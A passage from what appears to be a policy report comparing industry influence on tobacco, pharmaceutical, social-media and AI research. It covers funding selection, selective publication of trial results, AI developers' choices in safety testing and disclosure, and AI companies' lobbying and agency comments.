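The study can't show whether money changed the authors' minds or went to people who already doubted the danger. The difference may not matter much for the evidence as a whole. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose methods or views tend to favour it and then doesn't interfere in their work. Suppose that 50 teams use a method that finds harm in 80% of studies, and another 50 use one that finds it in 30%. If each team does one study, 55% of the studies find harm.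 If an industry then pays each team in the second group for two more studies, the share falls to about 43%, even though every scientist has been honest and nobody has changed methods.

The effect can grow over time because grants lead to publications, which lead to senior posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Pharmaceutical companies supported scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and some of those scientists became leaders of their field.

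### Remedies for tobacco research

In 1998 the cigarette companies settled lawsuits with the attorneys general of 46 US states. Under the settlement, the industry closed its research bodies and made its files public. Two years later Philip Morris started a new programme of outside grants, structured much like the Center for Indoor Air Research. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had worked with the centre.

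In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that tobacco companies had broken civil racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, in force since 2005, already obliged member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. It covers government policymaking, so scientific institutions had to write their own rules about research. The Wellcome Trust refused to support researchers who were also taking tobacco money. *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (Iso, Matsuo and colleagues, 2018) announced that the journal would go further and stop considering papers with tobacco funding.

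Even these rules left gaps. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) examined a foundation that Philip Morris International had financed. Several literature reviews that the foundation paid for relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing the studies' funding, which a reader could discover only by looking up each one. Closing particular organisations seems to have achieved less than making the files public, which researchers have used ever since.

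### Technology companies and academics

Abdalla and Abdalla used the history of the tobacco industry to examine 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They checked the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some time received a grant or award from one of the companies. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

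These figures count a professor as funded after a single award at any point in a career, and the funding of another 118 professors remained unknown. The share among all professors working on AI was also 58% (48 of 83), so the figures are not evidence that the companies singled out ethics for support. Abdalla and Abdalla did establish that few people in the field could study these companies without having taken money from one of them. When graduate funding and past jobs are also counted, only one of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had no tie to the companies.

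They chose tobacco partly for its shock value. Colleagues who read early drafts had said peer review would protect AI research from its funders, and they wanted those colleagues to consider whether they would say the same about research funded by cigarette companies. Medical journals used peer review throughout the years the Council for Tobacco Research funded studies.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such ties go undisclosed. The study checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had taken money from, worked for, or written papers with employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, recently enough that the journal's rules required disclosure. It found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared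 no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

A few people had most of the ties. Only 21% of the authors had one, but authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always did. The journals often asked such people to judge other scientists' work, and editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. None of those papers disclosed the editor's tie. The true numbers are probably higher, since only 14% of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs appeared in public records.

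This definition of a tie is broad. Someone with a Microsoft grant counts as tied when studying the social network X, and a prolific researcher may have worked with a platform only because it had the data. The 49% is therefore the share of papers that were open to influence, and the share that were biased could be much smaller. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) attribute the missing disclosures to lax norms rather than dishonesty. They found authors who thanked a company for funding and declared no competing interests in the same article. These findings concern social media research, and research on frontier models may differ, though Google, Meta and Microsoft are active in both fields.

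### Grants, credits and access

AI companies also pay for outside safety research. In late 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. An industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up another fund of about the same size with several philanthropists. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, the teams keep control of their conclusions, and the network will publish negative and inconclusive findings. Such terms would have ruled out much of what the tobacco lawyers did with special projects, but they leave open who chooses the research topics.

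AI companies also offer academics and nonprofits credits for free use of their models if they approve the project. Safety researchers may need to run a model many thousands of times. A group that has planned years of work around one company's models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if nobody at the company ever mentions the credits.

Social media research gives some idea of what can go wrong when academics depend on companies for access. In the mid-2010s the platforms let academics collect data widely, but they later withdrew most of that access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. In a large study of the 2020 US election, every experiment that Meta's academic partners designed needed the company's approval. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". In an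 earlier programme, Meta supplied data that left out nearly half of the users with identified political leanings, and academics published several papers before anyone noticed. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check it against.

AI researchers have one advantage here, because they can download some capable models and run them on their own machines without asking anyone. This works well for studying how a model behaves, but not for finding out how people use ChatGPT or Claude, or whether heavy users come to depend on them, because the companies hold the usage records.

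Some money goes to groups that argue about policy, such as the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California political committee to which OpenAI had pledged $10 million. Child-safety groups told the *San Francisco Standard* for an article of 1 April 2026 that the coalition had asked them to endorse its policy proposals without making clear that OpenAI was behind it. At least two groups withdrew when they found out. The article gave rise to stories that spring that OpenAI had secretly funded nonprofit research. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* has a headline about research but describes only requests for endorsements. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* also called the funding secret.

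OpenAI's role was on the public record. Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy organisation, had announced on 9 January that it and OpenAI were jointly backing a ballot measure on the subject. A form that OpenAI (2026) filed with the state later that month gives the committee's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The groups that the coalition approached in March had evidently not seen either, and the email they received left out OpenAI's role, so the disclosure in the state register was of little use to them.

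Some nonprofits have a larger worry about the OpenAI Foundation, which is closely linked to OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) calls it the largest nonprofit organisation in the United States. A funder of that size could support much of the civil society that watches AI companies, and those hoping for a grant might go easy on OpenAI. Selection can also favour alarm, because philanthropists who already considered AI a catastrophic danger fund much of the nonprofit research on that danger, and they too can choose people who agree with them. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm just as industry groups play it down, though she thinks industries can usually afford to do more of this.

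### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

The cigarette companies denied a harm that they knew about. Several AI companies announce dangers that many people outside the industry doubt, and Anthropic's policy paper names four kinds of catastrophe. It would be hard to fit that conduct into the 2006 judgment. (Social media offers a closer match. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children, and Meta replied that any deletions protected minors' privacy.)

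AI companies' safety research also produces methods that outsiders can use. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that tests models for bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Useful results alone do not rule out steering, since the Council for Tobacco Research also funded plenty of sound science. However, outside researchers can run Petri on Anthropic's own models, while the cancer biology the council funded gave them no way to test cigarettes.

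The evidence of intent is much thinner for technology companies too. Historians can say why tobacco lawyers chose particular grants because they have the lawyers' memos. Abdalla and Abdalla had only scattered leaks, such as one showing that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on some topics, and they say they cannot prove that technology companies mean to influence academics. This lack of proof should make critics cautious about motives, but it is weak evidence of innocence, because outsiders also knew little about why the tobacco council chose its grants before the lawsuits.

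AI research is also in a worse position than tobacco research was because it depends more on the companies being studied. Hirayama needed nothing from a cigarette company to study passive smoking, and anyone could buy the product. Universities and journals could refuse tobacco money and lose little. If AI researchers refused all help from developers, they would lose access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of use. Abdalla and Abdalla favour cutting most ties between academics and the industry, but admit that critical work is nearly impossible without the companies' cooperation and look to legislation to force access. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want a complete separation.

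### Which harms get studied

Of the tobacco industry's methods, control over which subjects get studied carries over most easily to AI, because it does not depend on lies or bad motives. A 2026 study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted social media research papers into five topics and found that industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in work on how the platforms themselves function. Work on the first topic looks for the cause of the harm in users, and work on the second in the product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with companies directing attention away from their products, but do not claim to have proved it. Another possible explanation is that researchers who want to study how people share headlines have more use for a partnership with a platform.

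In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Both covered discrimination, false information, harmful content and malicious use, but largely omitted addiction to chatbots and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI). Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety and only 10 with effects on users' thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no conference papers on deskilling.

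A keyword search of titles and abstracts will miss some papers, and psychologists publish elsewhere, so the count shows a gap in technical AI research but perhaps not in science as a whole. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the gap, which they say are based largely on their own impressions: companies study what the law requires, they study what customers notice, some harms are easier to detect than others, easy problems yield quick papers, and academics follow the industry's lead. The pattern was similar at FAccT, a conference that welcomes critics of AI, which might suggest that company money isn't the main cause. However, Google had sponsored FAccT in each of the three years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked.

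Even sincere companies have a commercial reason to study some dangers more than others. Few customers want to build a biological weapon, so a company can block such requests without losing much business. Deskilling and addiction would come from ordinary customers using the product as intended, and the remedy might be to use it less. Companies can therefore be expected to focus their research on harms like biological weapons, and their funding to draw outside researchers the same way. This incentive doesn't always prevail. OpenAI has given a grant for research on children, many of whom use its products in ordinary ways.

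It is harder for a regulator to notice that a harm was never studied than that a result was hidden. Officials who know a company tested its model can draw their own conclusions if it doesn't report the results, but a harm nobody has studied may simply look small. Letting researchers publish what they like doesn't fix this. Companies could instead pay into a common fund and let people who don't work for them choose the questions, but those people would still need the companies' data to answer many of the questions.

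## Testing one's own product and choosing what to publish: drugs and AI models

Drug makers have less room than the tobacco industry had to influence which questions scientists ask, because everyone agrees that new drugs must be tested for safety and effectiveness. But the company that hopes to sell the drug runs the tests, and for a long time it also largely chose which results doctors could read. Frontier AI developers likewise test their own models and choose what to publish. Medicine has decades of data on how this arrangement affects the evidence and has tried several remedies that AI policy could copy.

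### Two records of the same trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States pays for the trials and usually designs them. It picks the dose, the comparison treatment, and the primary outcome (the measurement used to judge whether the trial succeeded). To win approval, it must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the failures. It has had much more freedom over what it sends to medical journals, where doctors look for evidence. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's record of a drug's trials with what the journals published.

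In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published results. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a way that conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as the FDA had judged them. This left 31% of all the trials unpublished. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% (48 of 51) had succeeded.

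The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files, ranging from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. They still had a benefit in the full record, but a smaller one. Turner's team could not determine how much of the distortion came from companies and authors not submitting results and how much from journals rejecting them.

Authors can make a failed trial look successful by emphasising a different outcome, without falsifying any numbers. When a drug does nothing, a standard statistical test still has about a 5% chance of finding an effect on any one outcome. With ten unrelated outcomes, the chance of finding at least one effect is about 40%, which is why a trial's plan names the primary outcome in advance. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same 74 trials and 31 newer ones. The FDA's files were needed to establish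 that, in ten negative trials, the published articles reported success by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or switching the primary outcome with a secondary one.

Antidepressants might be an unusually bad case. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others, covering drugs and medical devices of all kinds. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67% favourable conclusions. These differences are far smaller than the sevenfold difference in reviews of passive smoking.

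The usual checks for bad methods did not explain the gap, since sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment). But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often. A company can also compare its drug with a weak rival, which these checks would miss. A more innocent explanation may be that companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising.

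The evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable safety results. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report such results less often than others or nearly three times as often. This limits the comparison with AI, because risk assessments of AI models are about harms.

### Registration, mandatory results and raw data

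In 2005, medical journals began refusing to publish trials that sponsors had not entered in a public registry before enrolling patients. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) later repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with roughly one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The published results overstated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05 on a standard scale, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The newer drugs' effect in the FDA's files was 0.24 on that scale.

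Five of the eight negative trials without an accurate report were of one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of it, and only the two positive ones were published in a journal. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for the five negative trials, whereas all 22 of the newer trials that had a number were published. This doesn't prove that registration made the difference, because the unregistered trials may have been older. Registration also didn't guarantee an accurate article, since two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had registry numbers and were published as successes.

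A 2007 law went further and required sponsors to post results, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains. Sponsors generally have one year after a trial's completion to post them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by this requirement have no results there. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

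The FDA's commissioner accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, blame most of the reporting lapses they have seen on missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Some of the overdue trials had public funding, so protecting sales can't explain all of the lapses. Sponsors have faced little risk of penalty. Fines can reach $10,000 a day, according to Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026), but by April 2026 the FDA had sent only 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports letters to two more companies that October.

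Companies are better at meeting a duty when it comes with a particular drug's approval. According to research described in RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, companies had completed the follow-up studies they owed the FDA after approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, and had published most of the results.

The FDA also gets data on individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun a company's analysis. A company that refused to provide the data would put its approval at risk, so the requirement needs little other enforcement. Outside researchers get much less. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry sponsors. The full trial plan was available for 359 (88%), but data were listed as available to others for only five.

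The FDA has recently begun publishing the letters in which it declines to approve a drug, though a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert* argues that publishing them for unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own rules. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) lists inspection records among the agency's next priorities.

### Which dangers to test

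A drug company has to show that its product works, so a sloppy trial usually hurts it. An AI developer that wants to release a model, by contrast, hopes to find no dangerous ability, and a weak test will often find none. The developer's choices about how to test therefore matter at least as much as a drug company's.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies tested and published about their leading models of spring 2026, several of which have since been replaced by newer ones. Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI (GPT-5.5) and Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) all tested their models for deception, automated AI research, and help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. To test whether a model could manipulate people, Google ran an experiment with human participants and Anthropic tried two scenarios about voter suppression and political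 polarisation, while OpenAI reported no such test in its system card. xAI reported nothing on automated AI research in its card for Grok 4.1, and four other companies published almost nothing on any of these dangers.

If a company leaves out a danger, its model may look safer than it is. One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies define dangerous abilities too narrowly and never discuss how they choose them.

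A company can also test for a danger without tying any decision to the result. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7's hacking ability at length, but its safety framework did not require a formal ruling on the results, even though the company's policy paper lists cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk.

### How hard to look

A model may have an ability that casual questions never reveal. Testers try to bring it out by giving the model tools, more time to reason, or more attempts, or by testing a version trained not to refuse. Developers call this elicitation.

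Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model solves a type of hacking challenge in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts and a 96% chance in 30. Anthropic reported how often Opus 4.7 succeeded in a single attempt on one set of challenges. OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts on another set, and Meta gave figures for between one and 30 attempts by Muse Spark. The right number of attempts to measure depends on the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in software on their own computer can fail 29 times unnoticed, while someone breaking into a live network may get caught on the first try.

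Other test settings can also affect scores. Anthropic ran its hacking tests with extended reasoning switched off and effort at the default level, although the model could use a separate tool to think between steps. This may have lowered the scores, but more reasoning doesn't always help. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly worse at hacking with its Deep Think reasoning mode than without it. Meta ran its most sensitive biology tests on isolated computers, without outside tools, and called the results a lower-bound estimate. Google left out two of seven AI research tasks because they needed internet access, and omitting them could have raised or lowered the average score.

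Testers can also overstate a danger. Testing a model without safeguards, using expert prompts and unlimited attempts, shows what a skilled thief could do with a stolen copy. Ordinary customers could do much less with the version on sale. Testing both versions is useful, but a developer that publishes only one set of results gives a misleading impression.

### Compared with what

Few test scores mean much without a comparison, so developers compare them with other results. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as "roughly similar" in hacking ability to its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one test, which involved attacking part of the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but did much worse than Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic had not released to the general public. Opus 4.7 matched Opus 4.6 in another test, so the summary is defensible.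 But from the Firefox result alone, Anthropic could have emphasized either the improvement over Opus 4.6 or the large gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Google's manipulation study shows the same problem. The odds of changing people's beliefs were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as in a comparison without AI. The previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the same figure, and Google concluded that the new one had not crossed its alert threshold. A company that always compares a new model with its last one can report "no meaningful change" even when the new model is much more persuasive than the alternatives without AI.

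The closest equivalent to a placebo-controlled drug trial is a human uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with the model or with only the internet, and measure how much the model helps. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had reported such a trial for the model under review. Anthropic had run them for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI had not mentioned one in its system cards since GPT-5. An industry body had helped pay for a laboratory trial that included an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a newer model may be on sale before the results are in.

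### Competitors as the baseline

Companies can also compare their model with a rival's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks allowed for this in some form. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own requirements, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under which Anthropic would also lobby the US government for regulation. In this case, Anthropic's assessment of a rival would determine both its own safeguards and its lobbying.

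One reasonable argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, strict safeguards on another protect few people and may drive away its developer's customers. Williams and colleagues accept that measuring the risk a model adds is generally sensible. But they object that a company can rarely establish that the argument applies, because it has to show that the rival's model is as capable as it appears, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. The company can see only part of the rival's safeguards, and the rival may have exaggerated its model's abilities to attract customers. The company also saves money if it overrates the rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards.

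Even if the company gets both right, the total risk may rise. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone. Small increases in accepted risk also compound. If five companies in turn each accept a model 10% riskier than the previous one, the fifth company's model is 61% riskier than the model that preceded the first company's.

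Meta's framework reserved its highest threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that model. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models from different companies could both fall below the threshold, since either could enable the catastrophe without the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the phrase.

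By 2026, AI companies' promises to pause development also depended on what their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and that some cited what competitors might do.

### Where the line lies

Every framework needs thresholds, and companies draw them in different places. Five of them reached these conclusions about biological and chemical weapons:

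| Model | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards against help with known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones |
| GPT-5.5 | "High" capability, below "Critical" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold, and so below the first critical level |
| Muse Spark | High risk without safeguards, moderate or lower with them |
| Grok 4.1 | No level assigned |

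Gemini looks the safest of these models. Google said that Gemini gave accurate and actionable information but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages. Gemini may have been able to provide less information than the other models, or Google may have used harder tests or set a higher threshold. Readers can't tell which from the published conclusions. Meta's conclusion isn't directly comparable with the others, because it describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic said that it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

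Some thresholds depend more on judgement than on test scores. Anthropic ran AI research tasks on Opus 4.7 but based its ruling instead on the trend in its models' general abilities and on the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had watched how staff worked and concluded that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. This may be better evidence than a test that has become too easy for the model. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the problems in one standard set of hacking challenges, for example, so that set can hardly measure further progress. But outsiders can't repeat an assessment that relies on Anthropic's own judgement.

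### What the system card omits and when it appears

Readers of a system card usually can't tell how many tests the developer ran. Milgrom's argument about selective reporting suggests they need to know this. The tests may also have been run on a different version of the model from the one on sale. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. It also referred readers to a report on the previous model for details of its methods.

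Almost no company had independent experts check its evaluations. Outside groups tested some models before release, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", so the testers could not have prevented any harm during that period. No other company in the index explained when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI drew criticism partly because it was more open.

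The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the remaining four companies an F. The institute has its own interest, since it campaigns for strict limits on AI, and in another part of its index it grades companies on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Readers can check most of the index's facts about testing against the companies' documents, but the grades depend on the standards of seven reviewers.

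Earlier promises of openness had mixed results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on pledges from 2023 and 2024 that included reporting their safety evaluations. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the pledges, so the scores rely on what companies chose to publish, and a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would get no credit.

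### What the law makes developers publish

Some publication is now a legal duty. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require a large developer to publish a report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must summarise

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework,
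- the results of those assessments,
- how far outside evaluators took part, and
- what else the developer did to follow the framework.

An Illinois law, SB 315, has the same list and also requires independent audits, according to the Future of Life Institute.

These laws make it harder for a developer to publish nothing, but the developer still chooses the tests, the elicitation methods, the baseline and the thresholds. A developer with a weak framework can comply by accurately reporting that it followed that framework. It can also publish the report on the day of release, too late for outsiders to object beforehand.

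The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, sets stricter standards for testing. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing, make evaluations reproducible, and draw out a model's capabilities as well as likely attackers could. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk. The European public may therefore learn less than Californians do, even though the regulator may learn more.

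None of these laws creates anything like drug approval. No developer has to show a regulator that its model is safe enough before releasing it, though such a requirement would encourage better tests. The US government can step in after a release, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its launch.

AI developers also lack agreed endpoints. In an antidepressant trial, the FDA can check whether patients on the drug improved more than those on a placebo. AI tests measure substitutes for harm, because nobody can ethically measure how many attacks a model causes. Medicine often relies on substitutes too. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that 98% of 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, reported only substitute measures. But doctors can eventually count heart attacks and find out how well cholesterol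 predicted them. AI developers have little comparable data on catastrophes.

### Registering AI evaluations in advance

A registry is the easiest of medicine's reforms to copy. Before testing a model for release, a developer would file a dated plan naming the dangers, the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the baseline, and the result that would trigger safeguards or delay. Outsiders could later compare the plan with the system card to find missing tests and changed thresholds, much as the FDA's files revealed switched outcomes in drug trials. In a related proposal, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies' commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept.

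Safety frameworks already serve part of this purpose when they set thresholds before a test. But they leave many details open, and companies can rewrite the frameworks.

Evaluators testing AI models often notice something odd that their plan didn't mention, and they should follow it up. Medical researchers separate the planned analysis from later exploration, and AI developers could do the same. Developers could also file the sensitive parts of a plan privately with a regulator and publish only a timestamp, which would keep test questions out of training data and attack methods away from criminals.

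A drug maker could hardly run a trial in secret before registering it, since the newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients. An AI developer can run many tests on its own computers in hours, see the results, and then register only the tests its model will pass. A registry would mainly restrain developers that were already honest, unless a regulator checked the company's computing logs for earlier runs or outside evaluators kept some tests to themselves. OpenAI already uses a set of 350 virology questions that an outside group, SecureBio, has kept unpublished.

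A registration rule would also need a means of enforcement. Journals could refuse to publish unregistered drug trials, and the FDA could withhold approval. AI developers need neither publication nor approval to release a model, and the missing results on ClinicalTrials.gov show that sponsors may not comply when they mostly just get reminders. Lawmakers could decide that unregistered tests don't count towards audits or the reports that state laws require. That would give developers a reason to register tests without giving the government power to approve models. But developers could still leave a danger out of the plan unless someone else had a say in what it must cover.

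## How a company's risk findings become rules

AI developers helped shape the state laws that now require them to publish risk reports, and they are trying to shape the federal law that may follow. They do this through system cards, agency comments, hearings, private meetings, draft bills and election money. The public record of these activities ranges from full to almost nonexistent, which limits what researchers can establish about a company's influence.

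### Public and private channels

| Channel in the United States | What officials get | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Comment to a federal agency | A written argument about a proposed rule or a request for information | Usually the full text |
| Testimony | Statements and answers at a hearing | Everything said in open session |
| Lobbying meeting or private briefing | Test results, warnings and requests | Spending totals and broad topics, but not what anyone said |
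| Draft bill | Wording ready to copy | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or a legislator introduces it |
| Trade association | A joint position for many companies | The association's statements, but seldom which member wanted what |
| Political committee | Help for or against candidates | Donations and spending, after a delay |

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other form of influence. They meant that companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, and supply standards and measurements that officials treat as the default. For example, if a company's safety framework contains the only worked-out scale for grading a model's ability to help with weapons, a legislator's staff will probably start from that scale, even if the company never asks them to.

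Wei and colleagues list 15 mechanisms in all, including donations, people moving between jobs in companies and government, and influence through academics, journalists and private standards bodies. Another is officials' tendency to adopt the views of people they know or look up to, which requires no misconduct. The experts came from academia, government and civil society, so they described influence as it looks from outside the companies. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies make them when it suits their interests.

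The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes work by researchers at four universities, who analysed 100 news stories from around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted 27 patterns of "corporate capture". One of the most common patterns was trying to sway officials with a narrative, usually that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Another was breaking or stretching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws.

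The 249 cases record conduct, but they don't show how often companies got the rules they wanted. Breaking copyright law may be wrong, but it isn't an attempt to write a rule, and an executive who complains about red tape is only trying to persuade. Neither would meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture without evidence that policy changed as a result. Journalists are also more likely to report what they can see, so a summit speech may appear in several news stories while a private meeting that changed a clause appears in none.

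The number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, according to a tally by the campaign group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. Industry organisations had hired 85% of them. *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a *New York Times* count showing that top AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million by late September, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

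Some of the industry's political money went to opposing sides. In December 2026, Amodei published a post about Anthropic's advocacy, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He wrote that the company had paid to support opponents of Leading the Future, an anti-regulation political group. Rivals' donations may partly offset each other, but only on questions where the rivals disagree.

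In the same post, Amodei wrote that for every opinion article he publishes in a major newspaper, many similar efforts happen behind the scenes and take up just as much of his time. He personally wrote several alternative structures for a 2024 California bill and most of a letter proposing amendments to it, and he phoned the governor.

### What companies tell agencies in writing

Comments to federal agencies are the best-documented channel, and the one Wagner had in mind when she described information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets (proposed rules and requests for information) from ten agencies. Removing comments shorter than two pages, extra attachments and near-identical copies from mass campaigns left 2,664. They used a language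 model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on about 100 comments they had labelled by hand.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. University and civil society comments of the same length cited more than nine, government bodies between eight and nine, and trade associations about seven. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

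Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves more than other groups did, because an earlier study had found this among food companies. About half of the business comments cited something the company had produced, but no group differed reliably from the rest. 38 organisations made 55% of the self-citations, and more of those organisations were civil society groups than businesses.

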